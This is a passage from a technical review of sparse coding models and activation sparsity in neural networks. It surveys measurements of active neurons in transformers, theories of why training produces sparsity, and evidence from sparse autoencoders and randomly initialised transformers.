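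ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the direction that represents word j. The theories above treat the middle sum as interference to be thresholded away. But if "December" and "Christmas" usually appear together, giving them overlapping directions makes each word evidence for the other, and the sum helps the reconstruction. The trained autoencoder did arrange related words in clusters and the months in a circle. It still needed the ReLU to suppress words that were wrongly activated.

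This arrangement was strongest when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. In a smaller experiment with 12 correlated features, the circle appeared when there were fewer than six dimensions, and with 12 dimensions the features were orthogonal. The objection therefore applies mainly to sparse coding models of a network's internal activations, where training determines the directions and there may be fewer dimensions than features. It is less of a problem for theorems about raw inputs, where the data determine the dictionary, though co-occurrence still violates their independence assumption.

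### Hierarchies

Patterns in images and language also form two kinds of hierarchy. In the first, a specific concept implies a general one. For example, every golden retriever is a dog and every dog is an animal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso model this by setting an atom's coefficient to zero whenever its parent is absent, and by allowing at most one child of each parent to be active. The second kind is composition, in which edges form wheels and wheels form part of a car. A flat dictionary can include an atom for wheels, but then it doesn't represent that wheels consist of edges. If it includes only atoms for edges, the edges that make up a wheel will regularly occur together, which contradicts the assumption of independence.

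Wen and Li acknowledge this problem. They write that a "hierarchical sparse coding model" would suit real images better than their own, and expect that it would require deeper networks. Shi and colleagues also leave hierarchical data for future work. Applying the flat model to one layer at a time would partly address the problem, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that the input in their patch model could be the output of an earlier convolutional layer. This approach would describe what the later layer learns from a given representation, but not how the layers develop together.

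Other theorists have started from hierarchy. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates data from a random grammar. High-level symbols expand into groups of lower-level ones, and several groups can stand for the same symbol. Deep networks learn the task by learning to treat equivalent groups alike. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added sparsity to the model, which makes the label insensitive to small shifts in where the informative parts appear. They found that networks acquire this insensitivity at the same point as they learn the hierarchical representation. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn random hierarchy models efficiently when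 trained one layer at a time. Their data consist of discrete symbols, without the continuous strengths and dense noise of x = Mz + ξ, so the result is not yet the hierarchical sparse coding theory that Wen and Li had in mind.

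## How sparse the activations of trained networks are, and why

If the neurons of a trained network correspond to the atoms of a sparse code, most neurons should be inactive on any given input. Researchers have usually found this in the many trained networks they have measured. But activations are also sparse in networks trained on random noise, which contains no atoms, so something other than the data must be at least partly responsible for the sparsity.

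### Counting active neurons

Most of the measurements come from transformers. Each layer of a transformer first lets the positions in a text or image exchange information, and then applies a small network to the vector x at each position separately. This small network, the MLP or feed-forward block, has one hidden layer. With ReLU neurons and no biases, its output is

ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩)v₁ + … + ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩)vₘ.

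It has the same form as the networks in the theory, except that the output weights v₁, …, vₘ are vectors instead of single numbers.

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 hidden neurons in each of its 24 layers, to fill in missing stretches of web text. Before training, when the weights were random, about 50% of the neurons were active at each position. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, although the training objective did not penalise activity. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

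The pattern was the same on text the model had not trained on. A vision transformer had an average of 6.3% of its neurons active, and BERT, a language model, had less than 10% active in every layer. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, were denser, with more than 10% active in every layer, and one type of layer in an all-MLP image network had more than half of its neurons active. Networks with the tanh function, which is flat at both ends but not at zero, did not become sparse.

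Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of a trained T5-Base at 409,600 positions to check whether the low average came from a few neurons that were always active while the rest never were. A few neurons were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active less than 10% of the time, and 99% were active more than 1% of the time. The least active neuron was active at about 0.001% of positions, or roughly four, so none was completely dead.

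*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) found many neurons that did stop working. In the six-layer language model it studied, between 2.6% and 7.1% of a layer's 32,768 neurons were active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word). In the first layer, however, 84% of the neurons switched off during training, and only 13% were active on any token in a batch of 8,192. The smaller sample does not explain the difference from T5, since a neuron active on 1% of tokens would be active about 80 times in such a batch.

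About 4.1% of the first layer was active on a typical token, which is 31% of the neurons still in use. In the last layer, where nearly all neurons remained in use, only 3% of those were active. The first layer is therefore sparse mainly because most of its neurons are no longer used. Only the last layer's sparsity resembles a sparse code, because it comes from neurons being selective. Wild and Anderson also showed that the network didn't need the unused neurons. After 5% of training, they permanently silenced every neuron that was inactive in the current batch, about 30% of the total, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Performance collapsed when they silenced the same number at random.

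Sparsity also depends on network size. When Li and colleagues widened the hidden layers of T5, the percentage of active neurons fell but their number rose. In a 32-layer version, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse. We would expect the effect of width if the extra neurons detected rarer patterns, whereas the percentage would stay the same if they merely duplicated existing neurons.

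### Measurements from 2026

Several recent papers have repeated the count in language models that use ReLU or its square, ReLU²(u) = max(0, u)². *BitSparse* (2026) covers two such models, including the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained a smaller model, GPT-nano. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, trained T5-Base again.

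| Network | Function | Neurons active after training | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 2.7% | Li and colleagues |
| T5-Base, trained again | ReLU | 30% | Peng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ReLU | 6.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Six-layer language model | ReLU | 2.6% to 7.1%, by layer | Wild and Anderson |
| GPT-nano, 124 million parameters | ReLU | 11% | Shvetsov and colleagues |
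| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | ReLU² | 18% | *BitSparse* |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | ReLU² | 7.3% | *BitSparse* |

All the figures are well below 50%, but they vary widely. The two figures for T5-Base differ by a factor of ten, even though both groups trained the same architecture for 100,000 steps on text from the same collection. A percentage from one training run is therefore weak evidence about the architecture and even weaker evidence about language.

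### Networks that almost never output zero

Most current language models do not use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common design is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each hidden unit has two weight vectors, wᵢ and uᵢ, and computes

hᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, x⟩ · SiLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), where SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The second factor is the gate, which uses SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. For s = −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, where ReLU would give exactly 0. Many of the hᵢ are small, but hardly any are zero, so counting zeros no longer measures sparsity.

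*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) instead measures how many entries of a network's activation vectors can be set to zero with little loss of performance. Its method, top-p masking, keeps the entries with the largest absolute values until those values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, the absolute values in the vector (5, −3, 1, 0.6, 0.4) sum to 10, so with p = 0.9 the mask keeps the first three entries and removes the other two, a sparsity of 40%. Lowering p removes more entries and eventually makes the network's answers worse. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the network retains at least 99% of its original performance.

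They applied the mask to every layer of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 families, and tested them on nine tasks. They compared masking the block's input x, the gate values, the products ⟨uᵢ, x⟩, and the intermediate vector h. The models generally tolerated the most masking in h, and about the same amount in each of the other three. It is surprising that the gate values were no more robust than the input, since the gate's function shrinks many of them towards zero and the input has passed through no such function. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. The trend was smoothest in Gemma 3, which they tested from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and less regular in Qwen2.5, whose width and depth do not grow in proportion.

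Critical sparsity also depends heavily on the task. The table gives results for LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in many positions in parallel over several rounds. It has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, but its average critical sparsity was substantially higher than that of the ordinary Llama models.

| Task | Masking h only | Masking x and h |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 83% | 76% |
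| HumanEval (programming) | 81% | 78% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69% | 63% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56% | 32% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 51% | 42% |
| Average of ten tasks | 68% | 57% |

Some large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many separate MLP blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. This routing is sparse by design, and activations inside each expert can also be sparse without being designed to be. In one Qwen3 model that sends each token to 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, Szatkowski and colleagues found that activations inside individual experts were about as sparse as those in ordinary models.

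A network with a critical sparsity of 68% can have fewer than 68% of its neurons off, because the measure allows masking to cause small errors, and even a vector without any sparse structure has many small entries. If the entries are independent Gaussian numbers, the half with the smallest absolute values contributes only 20% of the total absolute value, so top-p masking with p = 0.8 would give a sparsity of 50%. The measure is useful for deciding how much computation to skip, but a moderately high value is weak evidence of a sparse code.

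Shvetsov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that smooth functions can hide a ReLU-like pattern. They trained an image network, MaxViT-Tiny, with GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. About 70% of its neurons received negative total inputs, yet only 1.5% of the outputs counted as zero. They then replaced GELU with ReLU and trained for one more pass through the data. The share of zeros rose to 74%, while accuracy fell only from 70.30% to 70.15%. Most of the neurons that ReLU set to zero had been contributing little. MaxViT-Tiny has no SwiGLU-style gates, so the result may not fully apply to current language models.

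### Training on noise

The natural explanation for sparse activations is that images and text have sparse structure, which the network learns. Li and colleagues tested this in three experiments by training vision transformers on versions of ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, that they had altered to remove the structure.

- **Random labels.** They replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones, so that the labels gave less and less information about the images. Activity fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With all labels random, the early layers became sparser still and the later ones denser, but every layer stayed below 10%.
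- **Random images.** They drew every pixel independently from a uniform distribution. Such an image has no edges or objects. The first four layers were sparser than with photographs and the last few denser, and again every layer stayed below 10%.
- **Unlimited random data.** They gave each random image a random label and never showed the network the same pair twice. The first four layers were again sparser than with photographs, while the middle layers were considerably denser, with nearly 10% to 20% of neurons active.

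The third experiment is the most informative because memorisation cannot explain its result. In the first two, the network could memorise its training examples, and sparse activity might have helped it keep them apart. In the third, the random data was unlimited, so the network had nothing to memorise and could learn only that all classes were equally likely. Activity still fell far below the 50% level at random initialisation.

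The data have some influence, since the middle layers were sparser on photographs than on unlimited noise. But the early layers were less sparse on photographs, so one cannot subtract the sparsity found with noise and attribute the rest to the structure of images.

### A downward push at initialisation

Li and colleagues suspected that gradient descent itself reduces activity, and proved that it does so at the very start. Consider the last hidden layer of a network, and let pⱼ be the total that neuron j receives before the ReLU, its pre-activation. The output is f = Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ)vⱼ, and the squared loss for a target y is ½‖f − y‖². If neuron i is active, the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

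⟨vᵢ, f − y⟩ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(pⱼ)⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ − ⟨vᵢ, y⟩.

Before training, the output weights are random with mean zero, and independent of each other, of the pre-activations and of the target. The second and third terms are therefore zero when averaged over the weights. The first term is positive because it contains a squared length. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so on average it lowers every positive pre-activation.

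Suppose a network has one neuron with pre-activation 0.5, the target is 1, and the output weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the weight is +1, the output is 0.5 and the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation is −0.5, so gradient descent makes the neuron more active. If the weight is −1, the output is −0.5 and the derivative is 1.5, so gradient descent makes the neuron less active, with a gradient three times as large. The average derivative is 0.5, so the average effect is to make the neuron less active. This happens because an untrained neuron's contribution to the output is arbitrary, and reducing it lowers the squared error on average.

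The same is true of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification with many classes. With random output weights, an active neuron slightly raises the predicted probability of some classes, regardless of which class is correct. Reducing the neuron's activity therefore lowers the loss on average.

This proof covers only the start of training because it assumes the output weights are independent of the target. The first update breaks that independence. A neuron that responds to dogs will acquire output weights that favour the label "dog", which makes ⟨vᵢ, y⟩ positive on pictures of dogs. The third term then pushes the neuron's activity up. The theorem also gives only the direction of change, so it does not show that positive pre-activations will reach zero or predict that 2.7% of neurons will remain active.

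Shvetsov and colleagues extended the result to every hidden layer and proposed how the early push could have a lasting effect. Each step changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of its input, and inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so the weights drift downwards on average. Lower weights reduce the neuron's pre-activation on all inputs. The drift is fastest in the first steps, when the loss is largest, and the weights do not recover later. In a five-layer MLP trained on Gaussian inputs with random Gaussian targets, they saw this drift in the later layers but not in the first, whose inputs can be positive or negative.

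The explanation works well for plain MLPs and less well for transformers. In GPT-nano, the inputs to the hidden layers are roughly symmetric around zero, so the step that relies on non-negative inputs does not apply directly. Yet 89% of GPT-nano's pre-activations were negative, the highest share of any architecture Shvetsov and colleagues compared. They attribute the low share in a ResNet, about 44%, to batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean before the ReLU. But when Li and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a ResNet, activity changed little in most layers.

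An effect confined to the first few updates also could not explain, on its own, why neurons drop out of use later in training. In Wild and Anderson's language model, few had done so after 8,000 steps, and the large losses in the first layer came afterwards.

### Flat minima

Most explanations that cover the rest of training start from the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which arises because each step is computed from a small random batch of examples. Many researchers believe that this noise moves networks away from sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and towards flat ones. One measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight.

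Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argued that sparse activity is one way for a network to reach a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is well below zero on an input, small changes to the neuron's weights leave its output at zero and don't affect the loss on that input. A layer with fewer active neurons therefore has fewer weights that affect the loss on each input. A network could also become less sensitive to weight changes in other ways, such as by shrinking its weight matrices, so the argument needs further assumptions and measurements to rule these out.

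Their 2026 paper replaces this argument with an exact equation. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's activation. If the neuron is active, the gradient for its weight vector wᵢ is gᵢx, and if it is inactive the gradient is zero. The squared gradient for the whole layer is then ‖x‖² times the sum of gᵢ² over the active neurons. Averaging over the training examples and rearranging gives

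average number of active neurons = (average squared gradient of the layer's weights) / (average of ‖x‖²gᵢ² over active neurons).

For the cross-entropy loss, the numerator equals the trace of the Hessian plus a term that measures the curvature of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Peng and colleagues call this sum the augmented flatness, although a larger value means a sharper network. In a transformer, all positions share the same weights, and the gradients from different positions can partly cancel, so the equation applies to an equivalent network with a separate copy of the weights for each position.

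The equation holds for every layer at every stage of training, a clear advantage over the result for initialisation. But it also holds for sharp networks and for dense ones, so it can't explain sparsity without an account of how the numerator and denominator change. When Peng and colleagues measured both in a vision transformer, the numerator, augmented flatness, rose, especially early in training, but the network became sparse because the denominator rose faster. If the numerator doubles while the denominator grows tenfold, for example, the number of active neurons falls to a fifth. By this measure the network became sharper as it became sparser, contrary to what the phrase "flat minima" suggests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for this behaviour.

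Their experiments with modified networks are better evidence that the equation identifies relevant causes. They changed the ReLU so that its slope increases with its input, added biases meant to strengthen the noise from SGD, and kept the inputs to each MLP block large, which raises the equation's denominator. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k, the changes reduced the share of active neurons on test images from 8.7% to 5.5% and accuracy from 77.4% to 76.8%. In T5-Base, the share fell from 30% to 18% and the test loss improved slightly.

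Another of their experiments tested whether training favors neurons with zero output or neurons that are insensitive to small changes in their input. A silent ReLU neuron is both, because its output and slope are zero. Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch where the output is 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero, and trained vision transformers with them. In most of the deeper layers, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the flat stretch. A tendency to become insensitive to small changes can explain this result, but a general tendency to reduce activity can't. The networks also included the noise-strengthening biases, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

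### Large training steps

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) also explains sparsity by the noise in SGD, but says this noise depends on the step size. With large steps, the loss often falls and then stays roughly constant, because the weights jump back and forth across a valley instead of settling at the bottom. The noise grows with the loss, so it stays strong throughout this period. When the training schedule reduces the step size, the weights settle and the loss falls again.

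A diagonal linear network, which computes Σⱼ uⱼvⱼxⱼ, illustrates how the noise could produce sparsity. The gradient for uⱼ contains the factor vⱼ, and the gradient for vⱼ contains uⱼ, so the noise in each weight is proportional to the size of the other weight in the pair. Noise that multiplies a quantity tends to shrink it. If a number is equally likely to grow or shrink by 50% at each step, its average does not change, but one step up and one step down leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size. Fitting the data pushes the coordinates that the network needs back up, while the others decay towards zero. Earlier work proves this for a closely related process, assuming that a sparse solution exists.

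For other networks it is a conjecture. Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that the noise shrinks the gradients of the network's output. Inactive ReLU neurons have no gradient, so one way to shrink the gradients is for each neuron to respond to fewer inputs. The flat-minima account also depends on inactive neurons having no gradient.

To test the conjecture, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on three sets of small images. They measured the share of neurons that were active, counting each group of neurons with nearly identical activity as one. In a late layer, this share was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, one of the image sets, test error was also lower with large steps (35%) than with small ones (60%). They leave open whether the sparsity caused the improvement. Because their measure merges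 similar neurons, these percentages are not comparable with those for transformers.

Wild and Anderson's results partly support the step-size account. When they raised the peak step size from 0.001 to 0.003, the share of first-layer neurons active anywhere in a batch fell from 37% to 13%, but at 0.005 it rose to 20%. Large steps alone are not always enough. In diagonal linear networks, full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, did not find the sparsest solution even with large steps. Ahn and colleagues instead connect large steps to sparse activity through the thresholds that neurons learn.

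More than one of these accounts may be right. The initial push could explain the rapid early fall in activity, and the noise in SGD could explain why activity stays low or falls further. The weights also drift on random data, so the initial push does not require structure in the data. In the diagonal network, by contrast, the noise removes whatever the network does not need to fit its targets, so the final sparsity depends on the task. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' example, the inputs were Gaussian and had no sparse code, but the learned solution was sparse because the target depended on only 20 of 200 coordinates.

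### What sparse activations say about the data

Sparse activations in a trained network are weak evidence that its training data has a sparse code. A vision transformer trained on photographs and one trained on random images both end up with fewer than 10% of their neurons active in every layer. Dense activations are no better evidence that the data lacks a sparse code, because smooth activation functions can hide sparse activity, and a layer can respond densely to a sparsely coded input, as the copying layer in the opening section did.

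The measurements do support a different part of the theory. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof uses a threshold schedule, which could look artificial, to keep most neurons inactive. Real ReLU networks reach a similar state without anyone imposing it, so theorems about networks with few active neurons describe a situation that occurs in practice.

Sparse activity also brings some of the benefits that sparse coding predicts. Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-1k with at most 128 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer active at each position. It matched an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images, about 75%. When they added Gaussian noise to the test images, the sparse network scored 42.3% and the ordinary one 39.5%. When they trained both networks with 80% of the labels randomised, the scores were 30.8% and 25.4%. A threshold that removes dense noise would help with the noisy images,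 but so might any method that makes a network less sensitive to its inputs.

Comparing networks trained on natural and random data could still reveal the influence of a sparse code if the two kinds of data differed in little else. Li and colleagues' random images lack edges, but they also lack the correlations between neighbouring pixels that even a blurred photograph has. Gaussian images with the same covariance as photographs would keep those correlations and remove the sparse structure. If a network trained on them were just as sparse as one trained on the photographs, the sparse code would have no visible effect on how many neurons are active, though it might still affect what they detect.

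## Whether the model fits the activations of real networks

Theorists sometimes defend the sparse coding model by arguing that it mimics the intermediate activations of real networks. This claim can be read in two ways, which rest on different premises and need different evidence.

In one reading, x is the raw input, such as a photograph, and a network trained on such inputs develops a sparse hidden layer. This requires the inputs to have a sparse code. Training must also align each neuron's weight vector with an atom and raise the neuron's threshold until it responds only when that atom is present. Few neurons will then be active on any input, and the neurons' weight vectors will serve as a dictionary for the inputs.

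In the other reading, x is the vector of activations that a layer deep inside the network receives from the layers before it. Under the model, this vector is a sum of a few atoms, although it may have no zero entries, like the input in the four-dimensional example. This requires that the network represent each concept by a direction, that the directions add up when several concepts are present, and that only a few concepts be present at once. Theorems about one hidden layer would then apply to a layer in the middle of a deep network, at least while the earlier layers stay fixed.

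Either claim can be true without the other. If each neuron corresponded to one atom, we could find the atoms by examining neurons individually. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) identifies this as an obstacle to interpreting such models. Polysemanticity has led researchers to look for atoms that don't align with any single neuron.

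### Checks on image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked neuron activity in a Wide-ResNet during ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Activations became sparser as training went on, and they cite this to defend the rising thresholds in their proof. But networks trained on noise also become sparse, so this result, like the counts in the previous section, is weak evidence that the photographs have a sparse code.

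They also used the features in AlexNet's first layer as a dictionary and reconstructed photographs from sparse combinations of, on average, at most 4.05% of those features. The network had been through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool it. According to their theory, ordinary training leaves a dense mixture in each neuron and adversarial training removes it, so one would expect this kind of network to have the cleanest dictionary atoms.

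Olshausen and Field had already shown that photographs have sparse codes over edge-like patterns, so it is not very surprising that a layer of learned image filters can provide such a code. The percentage of atoms used is also hard to judge without knowing how many atoms the dictionary has per input dimension. With 25 per dimension, 4% of the atoms would typically be enough to reproduce any input exactly, including noise. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude only that the model captures real data "to certain degree".

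Wen and Li compared firing patterns in layers 2 to 5 of AlexNet under different kinds of training. In contrastive learning, which uses no labels, a network learns to give matching outputs for two altered copies of the same image. The neurons fired more sparsely when the alterations included random colour changes. In networks trained with labels, they fired sparsely with or without these changes.

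The architecture and the photographs stayed the same and only the alterations changed, so the difference must come from what the network learned. This makes the comparison more informative than a single count. Wen and Li propose that mixtures of colour produce dense firing, and that distorting the colours makes the network rely on sparser signals such as edges and shapes. The histograms fit this explanation, but they don't show that the remaining neurons point along atoms, because removing any signal that most images share would probably make a network fire more sparsely.

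### Counting atoms in language models

If a layer's input has a sparse code, the vectors for separate concepts should add. Klindt and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, using generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. This also held for photographs of a dog, a cat, and both animals. Over ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect. However, two objects in different parts of a picture are an easy case, and the test does not show how many atoms a typical vector contains.

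To find that number, one can fit a dictionary to a layer's activations and count the active atoms. The difficulty is that the fitting procedure returns a dictionary for any data at all. Deng and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that gives the right answer on artificial data where the answer is known. They considered four:

- the number of nonzero coefficients
- the final loss, ‖x − Mz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_d)
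- the average coefficient norm, which is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one
- the normalised loss, which is the final loss divided by λ times the largest coefficient.

Deng and colleagues average the quantities over a whole dataset before dividing. Suppose one input has nonzero coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 and a squared reconstruction error of 0.05. We set λ to a tenth of the largest coefficient, which they found to work best, and then double the activations to see which measures change.

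| Measure | Original activations | Doubled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero coefficients | 3 | 3 |
| Final loss | 0.201 | 0.804 |
| Average coefficient norm | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Normalised loss | 2.01 | 2.01 |

Counting nonzero coefficients gives a coefficient of 0.01 the same weight as a large one. The final loss depends on the size of the activations, so it can't be used to compare layers. The remaining two measures avoid both problems, and the normalised loss also penalises reconstruction error.

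On artificial data with 1,024 random atoms in 256 dimensions, these two measures came close to the true number of active atoms, weighted by strength, when the measured value was below about 20, but levelled off above that. They also clearly separated sparse data from three kinds of data with no sparse code: Gaussian vectors, vectors in random directions with occasional enormous lengths, and vectors of random signs. The raw count failed on the vectors with occasional enormous lengths, and the final loss failed on the Gaussian vectors.

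Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to the word vectors at the input of several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For every model, the loss was far below the value for Gaussian data. The number of active atoms grew with the length of the vectors, but more slowly. Many atoms had recognisable meanings. For example, the vector for "season" in GPT-2 split into atoms for television episodes, the seasons of the year and lengths of time.

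Deng and colleagues measured how sparse the activations were in every layer of four BERT models as the models read Wikipedia abstracts. All the layers were sparse by their measure, with codes that explained at least 98% of the variance. The input layer was the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers became sparser again. They suggest that the middle layers detect many higher-level features and that the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

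The controls do not rule out that the result comes from unequal variance rather than sparse structure. All three kinds of non-sparse data had equal variance in every direction, whereas real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. Gaussian data confined to 10 of 256 dimensions have no sparse structure, but 20 atoms (10 directions with both signs) can reproduce them exactly with at most 10 active at a time, so their average coefficient norm would be no more than 10. A Gaussian control with the same covariance as the activations would show how much of the result comes from unequal variance.

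### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. The directions overlap somewhat, but this does little harm because few concepts are present at once. Many concepts can fit because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) spells out the hypothesis's conditions, which amount to the sparse coding model with low coherence, many more atoms than dimensions and no noise term.

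A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for finding these directions. It computes a code and a reconstruction,

z = σ(Wᵀ(x − c) + b) and x̂ = M̂z + c,

where W and M̂ each have m columns, one per hidden unit, c is an offset, and σ is a function that produces zeros. With a plain ReLU, a penalty on the code keeps most units silent. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and a JumpReLU one passes on any value above a threshold unchanged. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus any penalty. If W and M̂ are equal and σ is a ReLU, the encoder is one step of iterative thresholding.

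Training such an autoencoder is close to the problem that the theorists study, since a one-hidden-layer network learns from data assumed to have the form Mz. But the autoencoder's loss directly rewards reconstruction, so success would not show that the language model itself learned atoms in the same way. In practice, autoencoders have had mixed success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, lists problems such as units that never activate, duplicate units, broad concepts that split into narrow ones, and results that vary with the random start.

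### When an autoencoder recovers the atoms

An ideal unit is active exactly when its atom is present, so it is active as often as the atom appears. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, asked whether forcing a unit to be active at the right rate would make it recover an atom. They set the rate by lowering a unit's bias when it was active too often and raising it when it was hardly ever active. On artificial data, units recovered atoms when the rate was within a certain range, an effect Chen and colleagues call neuron resonance.

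If an atom appears in a fraction f of inputs and a unit is active on a fraction p, the band is

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, n f),

where ≲ ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For an atom that appears in 0.01% of inputs, units with rates between 0.01% and 1% can find it if n is at least 100. With n = 20, the upper limit falls to 0.2%.

A unit can learn its atom even when it is active far more often than the atom appears. Suppose the atom's frequency f is 0.01% and the unit is active on 1% of inputs, including every input with the atom. Only one in 100 of the inputs that activate the unit contains the atom, but that is 100 times the atom's usual frequency, while most other atoms are no more common than usual. The average of these inputs therefore shifts towards the atom. At higher activation rates, this shift becomes too small to stand out against the other atoms, and at rates below f, the unit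 must be inactive on some inputs that contain its atom.

Chen and colleagues proved that, for a rate in this band, gradient descent with adaptive biases recovers every atom with high probability in a constant number of steps. The simplest form of the theorem assumes noiseless inputs, atoms that are random Gaussian directions, and exactly k atoms in each input, chosen at random and equally strong. The number of units must be at least of order d/pᵏ, which for k = 3 and p = 1% is about a million units per atom, before counting the omitted factors. The simulations used only about four per atom (262,000 units for 65,536 atoms), so the requirement seems to be mainly an artifact of the proof.

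The upper limit switches from √f to n f when the number of atoms, d, exceeds roughly n², where n is the number of entries in an activation vector. Chen and colleagues expect real language models to fall in this narrower regime, which would make the choice of rate important. Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, would need more than 5 million atoms to fall in it, and nobody knows whether it has that many.

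Because the atoms' frequencies are unknown, the practical version of the algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the units into groups with different target activation rates, which might range from 50% to 0.01%. In one artificial dataset, half of the inputs contained 3 atoms and the other half contained 20. The algorithm recovered all 128 atoms when the target rates were well chosen, but only 3.9% of them when the rates were badly chosen. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98% when it kept 20 units per input and 23% when it kept 50.

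The evidence from real models is less favorable. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 units on a late layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, from six random starts. The autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as TopK autoencoders did. But on average only 0.37% of the units in one run, or about 240, had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For TopK the figure was 0.32%. Nearly all the matches were among the tenth of units with the strongest peak activation, so rarely used units explain some of the disagreement. Even within that tenth, fewer than 4% of units had a match. If the theorem's assumptions held for this layer and both runs had recovered its atoms, far more units would have matched.

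### Random transformers

An autoencoder can also give convincing results on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. They then had another language model describe when each autoencoder unit was active, and tested whether that model could use the description to pick out the words that activated the unit.

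For the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, and reconstruction quality was often similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, consistent with earlier work that found a clear difference for one-layer transformers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word in the trained network's input with newly sampled Gaussian noise.

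The sparse structure in the control may already be present in the input. The input vector at each position depends only on the token there, so it is a single atom from a dictionary with one atom per token, even if all the atoms are random. Multiplying a sparse combination Mz by a random matrix W gives WMz, which has the same code z over a new dictionary WM. This argument covers only linear steps, and a transformer also has nonlinear ones. Heap and colleagues use toy models to argue that random networks may largely preserve sparse structure in their inputs, or even create it from dense inputs, but they leave open which of these happens.

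One measure did separate trained networks from random ones, the entropy of the tokens that activate a unit. It is low if the unit responds to one token and high if it responds to many. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models, which means that the random models' units mostly detected particular tokens at every depth. Training therefore adds something that the usual scores do not measure.

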